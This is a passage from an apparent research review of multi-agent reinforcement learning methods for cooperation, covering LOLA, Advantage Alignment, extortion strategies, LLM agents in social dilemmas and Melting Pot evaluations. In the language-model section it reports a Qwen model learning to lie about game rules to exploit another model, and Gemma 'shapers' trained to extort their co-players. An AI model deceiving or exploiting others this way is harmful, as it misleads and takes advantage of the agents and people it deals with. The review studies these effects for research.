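Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. The co-player cooperates with probability $y$, and the agent returns each act of cooperation with probability $r$ and otherwise defects. On average, the agent earns $V_1 = y(3-r)$ per round and the co-player earns $V_2 = y(3r-1)$. With $r=0.2$ and $y=0.5$, the first term of the LOLA gradient is $-0.5$, so an independent learner would reciprocate less. The second term is $3\eta(3-r)$, or 0.84 if $\eta=0.1$. The total is 0.34, so a LOLA agent reciprocates more. Once $r$ exceeds one third, the co-player earns more by cooperating, which is the condition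 Wolfe and Plotkin derived.

The example works only because the agent can respond to what the co-player did. If the agent had no memory and cooperated with a fixed probability $x$, the co-player's return would be $3x-y$. Changing $x$ would not affect the direction in which the co-player learns, so the second term would be zero.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for pairs of independent learners. The LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When they had to estimate the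 update from sampled games, their play matched it 66% of the time and their average reward fell to −1.17.

The researchers also paired different kinds of learner, including a second-order LOLA agent that assumes its co-player uses LOLA. Each row gives the average reward of the agent on the left:

| Agent | Against an independent learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
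| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA is the best choice in both columns, so someone who wanted only to maximise their own agent's reward would choose it over independent learning and would gain nothing from switching to the second-order version. Foerster and colleagues caution that they tried only methods that improve a policy in small steps, and that a wider search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

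In Coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, whereas independent learners took coins indiscriminately. When each agent had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour, the share was about 60%. The collective return is 0.6 points per coin at 80% and only 0.2 at 60%.

### The limits of LOLA

LOLA requires the co-player's learning rule and either its parameters or an estimate of them. The second derivatives are noisy when agents learn from sampled games. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), the computation they require also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

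The update also assumes that the co-player is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each assumes it can influence the other's learning without adapting to the other's influence. The extra term can push them away from policies that would otherwise be stable. LOLA may also update the same policy differently depending on how it is parameterized. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced a version without this problem.

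In 2020, Jesse Clifton and Maxime Riché proposed *learning tit-for-tat*, which applies reciprocity to the learning process itself. Unlike LOLA, this method has reciprocity programmed in. The agent trains towards an agreed measure of joint welfare and punishes its co-player if the co-player's policy seems to be changing in some other direction. Ordinary tit-for-tat responds to single moves, whereas this agent responds to changes of policy. It usually can't observe the co-player's policy, so it has to infer these changes from behaviour.

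### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, removed the need for second derivatives. They assume that a co-player chooses an action more often the higher its Q-value for that action. An agent can then influence the co-player by changing what it can expect to earn after each action. This leads to a simple change in an ordinary policy update, which makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage. At step $t$, agent 1 replaces its own advantage $A^1_t$ with

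$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

The sum is a running total of how well agent 1 has done recently compared with its expectations, $A^2_t$ is the co-player's advantage at this step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. Agent 1 learns to take actions that benefit the co-player if the interaction has gone well for agent 1, and to avoid those actions if it has gone badly.

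For example, let $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and 1 for the co-player. If the co-player has just cooperated unexpectedly, giving agent 1 an advantage of 2, the modified advantage is $-0.5 + 0.9\times1.8\times1 = 1.12$, and agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate in this situation. If the co-player has just defected, giving agent 1 an advantage of −2, the modified advantage is −2.12, and agent 1 becomes less likely to cooperate.

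This extra term closely resembles the intrinsic reward of Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator, which also multiplies a record of how the co-player has treated the agent by the agent's effect on the co-player. Zhou and colleagues designed their reward to produce reciprocity, whereas Duque and colleagues derived nearly the same product by asking how a selfish agent should act if its co-player responds to incentives. Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA's update contains a similar product of advantages.

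The extra term is zero at any equilibrium, so it does not disturb cooperation that is already stable. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term cannot move the two policies away from it once both have fully settled there.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat. In Coins, they cooperated with one another and with a player that always cooperated, and a player that always defected could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues also used a negotiation game in which two agents bid for items that one of them values more than the other does. Agents trained with ordinary PPO bid high for everything. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other but kept cooperating when PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and avoided exploitation.

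The largest test used a seven-player version of Harvest in which each agent sees an image of its immediate surroundings. Five copies of a trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that overpicked. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit others scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 and the next best method scored 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do much worse.

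### Extortion

Steering how a co-player behaves need not lead to a fair outcome. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that allow one player to insist on an unfair share of the gains. These strategies respond only to the previous round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, either player can choose its probabilities of cooperating so that the two average payoffs always lie on a straight line. With Axelrod's payoffs, where mutual defection pays 1, an extorter $X$ that uses a factor of 3 against a co-player $Y$ enforces

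$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

Here $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the players' average payoffs in a very long match. Whatever $Y$ does, $X$ gains three times as much as $Y$ compared with mutual defection. One strategy that achieves this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the co-player and 0 after mutual defection. The results against three simple co-players are as follows:

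| How often the co-player cooperates | Extorter's average payoff | Co-player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Against a co-player that always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. It averages $(7\times3+4\times5)/11=3.73$, and the co-player averages $(7\times3)/11=1.91$. Any increase in the co-player's payoff raises the extorter's by three times as much, so the co-player does best by always cooperating, even though two ordinary cooperators would earn 3 each. Tit-for-tat enforces the same kind of relationship with a factor of 1, which gives both players the same average.

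People sometimes give in to extortion. In the 2016 experiment *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs. When the match was long and the volunteers knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned through mutual cooperation.

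Extortion fails when both players use it. The Aperiodical, a mathematics news site, points out that they end up constantly defecting. Once both have defected, neither ever cooperates again.

### When extorters learn

Extorters that continue to learn can escape this trap. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studied *learning-aware* agents, which play a long series of games against a co-player that updates its policy between games. A learning-aware agent remembers the whole series and maximises its total reward over it, so it can benefit from giving up reward early if this teaches the co-player to cooperate later.

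Agents that anticipate a partner's learning steps learned to extort independent learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even after starting as unconditional defectors. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 2 and its victim −1. Independent learners are easy to extort because they adjust toward whatever earns the most reward, which against an extorter is cooperation.

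Meulemans and colleagues then let two of these extorters play each other while both continued to learn, and they became cooperative. Each extorter gives the other the same incentive by making cooperation more profitable, so both learn to cooperate more, which two fixed extorters can't do.

Learning-aware agents had to play both independent learners and one another to reach cooperation. Games with independent learners move them from defection towards extortion, and games with one another move them from extortion to cooperation. When a group contained both kinds of agent, the learning-aware agents ended up cooperating with each other, even if they had all started as defectors. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other because none of them updated its policy during a series of games, so none could observe that its own conduct affected what another agent learned.

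This account also explains why LOLA works. LOLA simulates the co-player learning as an independent learner, which gives the agent an incentive to extort. But the simulation starts from the co-player's actual policy, and the co-player is also a LOLA agent. After a few simulated steps, the co-player still behaves much like an extorter, which gives the agent an incentive to cooperate. After many steps, the simulated co-player becomes an ordinary independent learner, and only the incentive to extort remains.

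Meulemans and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of imagined steps. Pairs of LOLA agents then earned little, as they would if they had learned to defect. But when the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 steps and trained a new independent learner against it, the learner cooperated on unfair terms. The LOLA agents had therefore been trying to extort each other. Adding an ordinary update against the co-player's actual policy increased their rewards.

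Outside such simple games, a learning-aware agent has to account for how its co-player trains. A co-player usually updates from a batch of many games at once, so the agent's action in one game slightly changes the co-player's later behaviour in all of them. Meulemans and colleagues' algorithm therefore credits each action with the later rewards in the whole batch. Earlier methods, including the shaping method that Zhou and colleagues tested against their Reciprocator, gave too much weight to the current game. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same neural network with that shaping method, the whole group ended up defecting.

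They also tried their algorithm in a small two-player version of Cleanup. Learning-aware agents got independent learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap them less. The independent learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods, because the river was cleaner and there were more apples. When learning-aware agents played each other after training in a mixed group, they divided the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained with other methods did.

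### Learning within a single match

Meulemans and colleagues still needed two kinds of agent, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly enough to observe the other's learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that the same agent can play both roles. They used sequence models, neural networks that take the whole history of a match as input. Such a network can adapt to its co-player during the match without changing its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. Training changes the parameters more slowly, over many matches.

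The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in Meulemans and colleagues' study, in matches of 100 rounds. Half of their matches were against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities drawn at random, one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round. The agents could tell which kind of co-player they had only from its behaviour. In theory, selfish players who know that a match will last 100 rounds should defect throughout, but Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the match had no fixed end.

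They trained agents with two algorithms. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method closely related to the A3C that Hughes and colleagues used. The other was their own *predictive policy improvement*, in which the network learns to predict its own actions as well as the observations and rewards that follow. The agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the return $\hat Q(x,a)$ from taking action $a$ after history $x$. It then adjusts its predicted behaviour $p$ in favour of actions with higher estimates:

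$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta \hat Q(x,a)}$$

The network first learns from 200,000 matches between random fixed strategies. It later trains again on the games that result from the improvement, so its next prediction takes that improvement into account.

With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, with ten runs for each condition. In one, they told agents at the start of each match whether their partner was another learner or a fixed strategy, and if it was fixed, they also gave them its five probabilities. In the other, they trained agents only with another learning agent. Each change led to mutual defection.

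In the first variation, the agents still met the same range of co-players, so variety alone was evidently not enough. An agent that knows who it is facing does not have to learn this from the co-player's behaviour, so it has less reason to adapt during a match, and the co-player has less opportunity to shape it. Baker (2020) also found that agents learned reciprocity only when they were uncertain about each other.

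To find out how cooperation developed, Weis and colleagues recreated the process one step at a time. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. In test matches, it soon identified its co-player's strategy and switched to the best reply, cooperating if the strategy rewarded cooperation and defecting if it did not.

They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a match, and the new agent learned to extort it. With predictive policy improvement, the extorter earned about 0.9, slightly less than the 1 available from mutual cooperation but more than its co-player earned. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25. Its behaviour was irregular, which suggests it had found a more complicated weakness in the particular agent it was trained against.

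In the third step, two extorters played each other while both continued to train. Within a match, each one's attempt at extortion led the other to cooperate more. Training then reinforced this cooperation, and the agents that used predictive policy improvement became cooperative. The A2C agents also began to cooperate more at first, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting.

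In the full mixture, matches with fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, which leaves them open to extortion, and matches with other learners turn mutual extortion into cooperation. The agents' behavior early in mixed training fits this explanation. They tried to extort each other at the start of a match and cooperated more as it went on, but they mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not respond like tit-for-tat.

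The evidence for this mechanism is strong for predictive policy improvement but weaker for A2C, because A2C was unstable in the third step. All of the evidence comes from a single two-player game in which cooperating takes one move. Weis and colleagues prove that predictive policy improvement has stable points, where each agent's predictions match the behaviour they produce, but they do not prove that these points are cooperative.

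### Language models that learn to reciprocate

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make language models selfish, even though they are also sequence models that learn in context and their training text includes a great deal about human cooperation. Piche and colleagues trained several small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own rewards in three games against copies of themselves. All of them learned to play greedily. This agrees with Weis and colleagues' finding that agents defect when they train only with each other.

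One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with neutral labels for the two actions so that the models would not recognise it. Another was a silent negotiation over several items. In the third, Trust-and-Split, each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, while the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share proportional to their request. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points. If they tell the truth about their hands and give all the coins to the player who values them more, each averages 50.

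Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. During training, the model also played earlier versions of itself, which made it less likely to adapt only to its latest habits. The results in Trust-and-Split, averaged over eight runs, were:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
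| Trained on total reward | Trained on total reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on total reward | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on total reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the total reward did best with each other but were easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less with each other but were much harder to exploit. They were not entirely fair, since they took more than their share from unconditional cooperators. They also did this in the silent negotiation, earning 134 to a cooperator's 103.

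The extra term in the update was essential. When Piche and colleagues removed it but kept the earlier versions as co-players, the models became greedy in all three games. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the negotiation games.

Piche and colleagues also tested whether a new learner could exploit a fixed agent, as Lerer and Peysakhovich had done in Coins. They first trained a selfish Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, which they set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit it. Sometimes the Qwen model lied about the rules, claiming for instance that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. When a selfish learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent instead, it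 learned to cooperate.

The training was not fully reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires the co-player's advantages, which a developer would not normally have for another company's model. The finished agent does not need them to play.

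### Shaping as exploitation

A month earlier, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) had used a related method to train language models that exploit others. One copy of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the shaper, played five consecutive games of 20 rounds against a second copy, its co-player. The co-player updated its parameters after each game to earn more, while the shaper updated only after all five. The shaper also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, so it could track how its co-player was changing.

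In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two independently trained models ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 and its co-player earned 0.10. This is harsher than the extortion that Press and Dyson described, which leaves a cooperating co-player better off than mutual defection would. Here the co-player would have earned more by always defecting. The shaper started out fairly cooperative, cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it further. It was about as successful against co-players with different initial tendencies to cooperate. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past play did not have this effect.

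The same method could also help both players. In the Stag Hunt, two independently trained models usually ended up hunting alone and averaged 1.30, but with a shaper, both hunted together and earned 3.96. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues got the shaper to establish mutual cooperation by changing its rewards so that this outcome gave it the highest reward. How the shaper used its influence therefore depended on what it was rewarded for.

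The shaper only needed to play repeatedly against a co-player that was still training on the results. It had no access to the co-player's parameters or learning rule. Freezing a model's parameters before it meets strangers would prevent this kind of exploitation, but not every kind. Weis and colleagues' frozen agents still adapted during a match, which was enough for a new agent to learn to extort them.

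## How the agents fare with new partners and in larger groups

Most of the agents described so far have played only with copies of themselves and one or two kinds of selfish partner. The table compares their results. Here, a selfish partner profits if it earns more by defecting against the agent than by cooperating with it.

| Agent | What it must observe | Players | Can a selfish partner profit? | What breaks it |
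|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | Co-player's actions and rewards | 2 | Not in Coins | A different idea of cooperation |
| Own-reward switching agent | Its own rewards | 2 | Yes, in risky Pong | Rare, large losses |
| Guilty agents | Everyone's rewards | 5 | Yes | A persistent free-rider |
| Envious agents | Everyone's rewards | 5 to 7 | Less, because of fines | Mutual fining |
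| Self-referenced agents | Others' observations and actions, in training | 3 to 7 | Unknown | Narrow views, unequal values |
| Niceness-network imitators | Innovator's states and actions | 2 and 5 | Not in Cleanup | Unequal roles |
| Reciprocators | Full state, all actions and rewards | 2 | Very slightly | Partners that become predictable |
| Influence agents | Others' actions | 5 | Unknown | A new algorithm or altered game |
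| LOLA | Co-player's parameters, or an estimate | 2 | Not with the learning rules tried | Looking many steps ahead |
| Advantage Alignment | Co-player's advantages, in training | 2 and 7 | Not in two-player tests | Unstable training |
| Learning-aware agents | A whole series of games | 2 | Unknown | Training only with their own kind |
| In-context learners | The current match | 2 | Unknown | Knowing the partner's type in advance |

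These results allow only a rough ranking, because the games and the selfish partners differed. Most of the agents that resisted a selfish partner did so in two-player games, often very small ones. For example, Meulemans and colleagues used a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares. Two kinds of agent resisted selfish partners in larger groups: the imitators in five-player Cleanup, and Duque and colleagues' agents in seven-player Harvest.

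Some of the failures come from an agent's incentives and would remain even with perfect information and unlimited training. A guilty agent, for example, would still clean for a free-rider. Others are failures of learning. The own-reward agent has better incentives but misjudges its partner in risky Pong, an error that a long enough match would correct. Self-referenced agents perceive false gaps through a narrow window, and some Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. A selfish partner can profit from either kind of failure, since an agent that misjudges defection also fails to deter it.

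### What self-play leaves out

Researchers usually report the collective return of agents trained and tested together, which is weak evidence of whether those agents can be exploited. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, two unconditional cooperators earn 300 each, and so do two tit-for-tat players. Against a player that always defects, the unconditional cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets 500, while tit-for-tat gets 99 and the defector 104. The two strategies differ only in how they respond to defection, which never occurs when either one plays against a copy of itself.

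Self-play training has the same gap. Once two copies cooperate reliably, defections occur only as occasional random moves. The agent's response to them then hardly affects its return, so later updates can weaken that response without a visible drop in performance. Cooperation may also depend on which other agents are present, as it did for Eccles and colleagues' innovators, which went back to free-riding once the imitators were gone.

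### Melting Pot

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios for measuring how agents cope with new partners. Researchers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like, then test them alongside bots that the agents did not meet in training. If the agents outnumber the bots, the scenario tests whether the group keeps cooperating when a few players are unfamiliar. If the bots are in the majority, it tests whether an agent can adapt to their conventions without retraining. To build many of the bots, the designers train a network in several basic behaviours and write a short script that chooses between them. For instance, one bot in the game Cleanup cleans only if other players are cleaning.

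The main score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding the bots. Agapiou and colleagues rescale it so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an *exploiter*, a selfish learner trained directly on that scenario.

Agapiou and colleagues trained standard algorithms on each agent's own reward, and prosocial versions on the group's average reward. The prosocial agents scored lower overall. But in Cleanup only prosocial agents did significantly better than random, and they also did best in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Harvest. They conclude that doing well across the whole suite would require agents that can switch between self-interest and prosociality depending on the situation. Reciprocity is one way to do this, but none of their baselines had it built in.

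Scores on this scale can be misleading. In Coins, every trained agent appears to do well because the random agent does so badly, yet none of them learned to cooperate. In the Cleanup scenario where free-riders visit the group, even the exploiter did no better than the random agent, because exploiters make up most of the group and leave the river dirty whoever visits. A score of 1 can therefore be easy to exceed in a social dilemma, which may help to explain how Duque and colleagues' agents reached 1.63 in Harvest.

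### A contest won by scripts

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition in which teams entered agents for four games: Cleanup with seven players, a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight, a territory game with nine, and a farming game with sixteen. In the farming game, berries ripen fastest if everyone plants the same colour, but the players prefer different colours. In the final round, agents from 23 teams faced 51 scenarios the teams had not seen, and eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

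The winning team's agents used no learning and followed scripts written for each game. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, they began Cleanup by lining up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water went to clean and the others at the wall went to eat. One cleaner switched to eating if it had seen at least two other players in the water during the last 20 steps, and the other switched if it had seen at least three.

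The appendix also describes a scenario with reciprocating bots, which would start cleaning if one of the agents did. The agents lined up to recognise one another, got a bot to start cleaning, and then did nothing but eat. Reciprocity that is easy to trigger and slow to withdraw gives agents a reason to stop cooperating, however well the bot perceives what others are doing. Another team similarly concluded that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, bots that retaliated only after a second or third defection encouraged its agents to defect.

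High-scoring teams often left the bots with poor returns, especially teams that used hand-written rules. In the territory game, two agents killed the only bot and then shared the land. This didn't lower their score, because the bots' returns weren't counted. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but their ranking measured only whether agents achieved their goals. They now recommend using several measures of welfare. They also recommend ranking teams game by game, since the top two teams excelled in a few games and did badly in others.

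Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to find out which social skills the entries had. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it required. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. For each entry they estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each skill $j$ and a base rate $\rho$, which applies where a scenario does not require the skill. The expected score in scenario $i$ is

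$$\Lambda_i = \prod_j \left[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\right]$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario requires skill $j$ and 0 if it does not. With a base rate of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.6, for example, an entry would score 0.70 where no skill is required and 0.44 where only reciprocity is.

The high-scoring entries had higher base rates, so much of their lead came from scenarios that required none of the seven skills. Some lower-scoring entries had significantly higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. But the model estimates these abilities from scores alone, and some of the skills were required in only a few scenarios. An entry could get a high estimate for reciprocity by exploiting bots that reciprocate, as the agents in Cleanup did.

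*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026), a newer paper that uses the suite, makes training more stable by separating out a cyclic component of the agents' updates that can keep them circling instead of settling. In Cleanup, its best version got the top score among the methods compared, which was scaled to 100, and the same learning algorithm without the change scored 86. The higher return does not show whether a selfish newcomer could benefit from the agents' work without contributing.

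The successor to the 2023 contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), uses agents built on language models and keeps Melting Pot's emphasis on how well cooperation generalises. The unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot are all bots, but Agapiou and colleagues suggest using the bots' returns as an indication of how trained agents might affect people. By that measure, many of the 2023 contest's leading entries did poorly. The volunteers who gave in to extortion in the 2016 experiment were playing against fixed strategies, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about how people would fare with agents that learn.

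### Punishing one agent in a group

A reciprocator in a group faces an attribution problem. If it stops cleaning the river in response to one free-rider, all the agents lose apples, including those that were cleaning.

Suppose each of five agents can give up 1 unit of reward to produce 3 units, which all five share equally. Each contribution then gives every agent 0.6, and a free-rider gains 0.4 by keeping its 1 unit. If one contributor stops in retaliation, the free-rider loses 0.6, which is enough to deter it. But the other three contributors also lose 0.6 each, so three quarters of the harm falls on agents that did nothing wrong.

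This problem is worse in larger groups. With 20 agents and the same total benefit, an agent gains 0.85 by free-riding, and each contribution that another agent withdraws reduces its payoff by only 0.15. Six contributors would have to stop together to deter it, and the 13 who kept contributing would each lose as much from the withdrawals as the free-rider.

Retaliation can also set off more retaliation. An agent might, for example, contribute only if everyone contributed in the previous round, and fail to contribute by mistake one time in a hundred. With two such agents, the first mistake would end cooperation after about 50 rounds on average. With 20 agents, it would do so after about 5.5 rounds.

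Better perception would prevent some of the mistakes, but it would not solve the incentive problem. Even an agent that knows exactly who is free-riding cannot withhold clean water from that agent alone. A fining beam can target a single agent, though Hughes and colleagues found it very wasteful. Two other approaches split the group into pairs, so that each agent can respond to one partner at a time.

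### Choosing partners

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), 20 selfish Q-learners choose whom to play with. In each round, every agent sees every other agent's last action and picks a partner for a single game of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; if only one defects, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. The chosen agent cannot refuse, but it sees the chooser's last action before it moves.

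Agents paired at random learned to defect and never stopped. When agents could choose their partners, cooperation developed in stages across the 14 runs. For about 2,500 episodes, nearly all the agents defected. They then learned to choose partners that had cooperated, at first to exploit them. Cooperators therefore played more often, which gave them more chances to earn rewards from one another. Agents also began to defect against partners that had defected. By episode 10,000, about 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their most recent game. After about 15,000 episodes, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

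Anastassacos and colleagues call the strategy that emerged tit-for-tat, but unlike in Axelrod's version, each agent copies its partner's last action even if that action was toward a different agent. This is *indirect reciprocity*, in which an agent treats another according to how the other has treated third parties.

The arrangement discourages agents from punishing defectors, because an agent that does so has now defected in its own latest game, and others are less likely to choose it as a partner. Unconditional cooperators avoid this penalty but are still protected when others punish defectors. Late in training, they earned more than the agents that did the punishing.

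The agents went through the stages faster when they made more random moves, but they cooperated less in the end. With too few random moves, they did not learn to cooperate even with twice as many episodes.

Partner choice does not completely exclude defectors, because other agents cannot refuse to play with them. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) also lets any agent, whatever its reputation, select a partner and play ten rounds with it. Agents in such populations still have to learn to retaliate.

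In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (August 2026), Son, Hailes and Musolesi studied agents that can play only with their neighbours in a network. They used 32 deep Q-learners, each of which saw only its partner's last action, and generated 100 networks of each of three types. At first, they matched neighbours at random.

Dense networks mostly ended in defection. In randomly wired networks, most runs reached complete mutual defection when the probability of a link between any two agents was above 0.2, or about six neighbours per agent. Mutual defection was less common in networks with longer paths between agents. In scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links, it never rose above 60% of games when the average path was longer than three links, but often exceeded 80% when the average was below 2.5.

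Son and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an agent with many neighbours rarely faces the same strategy several times in a row, so if it defects, its next partner is less likely to defect in return. This has much the same effect as making the agent care less about the future. Second, short paths between agents let defection spread through the population faster.

The researchers then let the agents choose partners from the whole population, and mutual cooperation spread even though every agent was linked to every other. But when agents saw one past action and were also told which agent they were facing, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. When they saw five or ten past actions, it rose above 50% and was no longer significantly different from the level in groups where agents weren't told who they were facing.

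Identifying partners to the agents can reduce cooperation, even though reciprocity needs a target. Son and colleagues attribute this to defectors having an easier learning task. A defector only has to learn to exploit the agent it has chosen, while a popular cooperator meets many defectors and has to learn to retaliate against each one separately. This is a failure of learning, because a cooperator that had learned all of these responses would be safe. Giving agents a record of their partners' conduct avoids the problem, since they can apply one rule to everybody.

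Without identities, however, longer records slowed the spread of cooperation. Mutual cooperation took about 100,000 rounds to reach its highest level when agents saw five or ten past actions, but spread within about 50,000 when they saw only one. Retaliators have some defections on their record and unconditional cooperators have hardly any, so a long record helps defectors identify the cooperators and exploit them.

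### Reputation

With a reputation system, agents can respond to conduct that they did not see. This creates another attribution problem, which Lin and colleagues call the influence attribution problem. In their game, an agent's gift to one player affects its reputation, and its reputation affects what other players give it later. For a gift $a_{i\to j}$ from agent $i$ to agent $j$, the simplest effect on a later gift from agent $k$ is

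$$\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a_{i\to j}} \times \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \sigma} \times \frac{\partial a_{k\to i}}{\partial s_i}$$

where $\sigma$ is $j$'s rating of the gift and $s_i$ is $i$'s reputation. Suppose that giving costs 1 per unit and brings the recipient 3, that a reputation is the average of ten ratings, and that players give in proportion to it. If the agent gives 0.1 more, it pays 0.1, its rating rises by 0.1 and its reputation by 0.01. Each later giver then gives 0.01 more, which is worth 0.03 to the agent. The extra gift pays for itself only after four such encounters, and by then the agent has done many other things that might explain the reward.

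Real chains branch further, because a rating also changes how the rated player treats others. Lin and colleagues' learner calculates all these effects together. When each pair could meet only once in each role, so that no one could repay a favour directly, the learner earned 79% of the full-cooperation reward, down from 99%. It still varied its gifts sensibly but gave everyone the same rating. The part of the calculation that guides its ratings had become five times weaker, which suggests a failure of learning.

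The method worked well in larger groups. In populations of 5 to 30, the learner earned 93% to 95% of the reference reward against players that followed *stern judging*. Under this rule, a player earns a good reputation by helping players with good reputations and refusing to help those with bad ones. Stern judging removes the flaw in Anastassacos and colleagues' system, where punishing a defector damaged the punisher's reputation.

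The learner remained selfish even when agents had reputations. In a version based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, it also exploited stern-judging partners in good standing to get the payoff of 5. A selfish agent will cooperate only as far as the rating rule makes this worthwhile, so any gap in the rule weakens the incentive to cooperate.

In June 2026, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had ten agents develop their own rule, whereas Lin and colleagues' other players already had a working one. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. It updates the scores before a game using information from its neighbours in a network, and afterwards using its last two interactions with its partner. It learns from the game's rewards how to make both updates and how to act on the scores. An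 additional term in training pulls its scores towards its neighbours' average.

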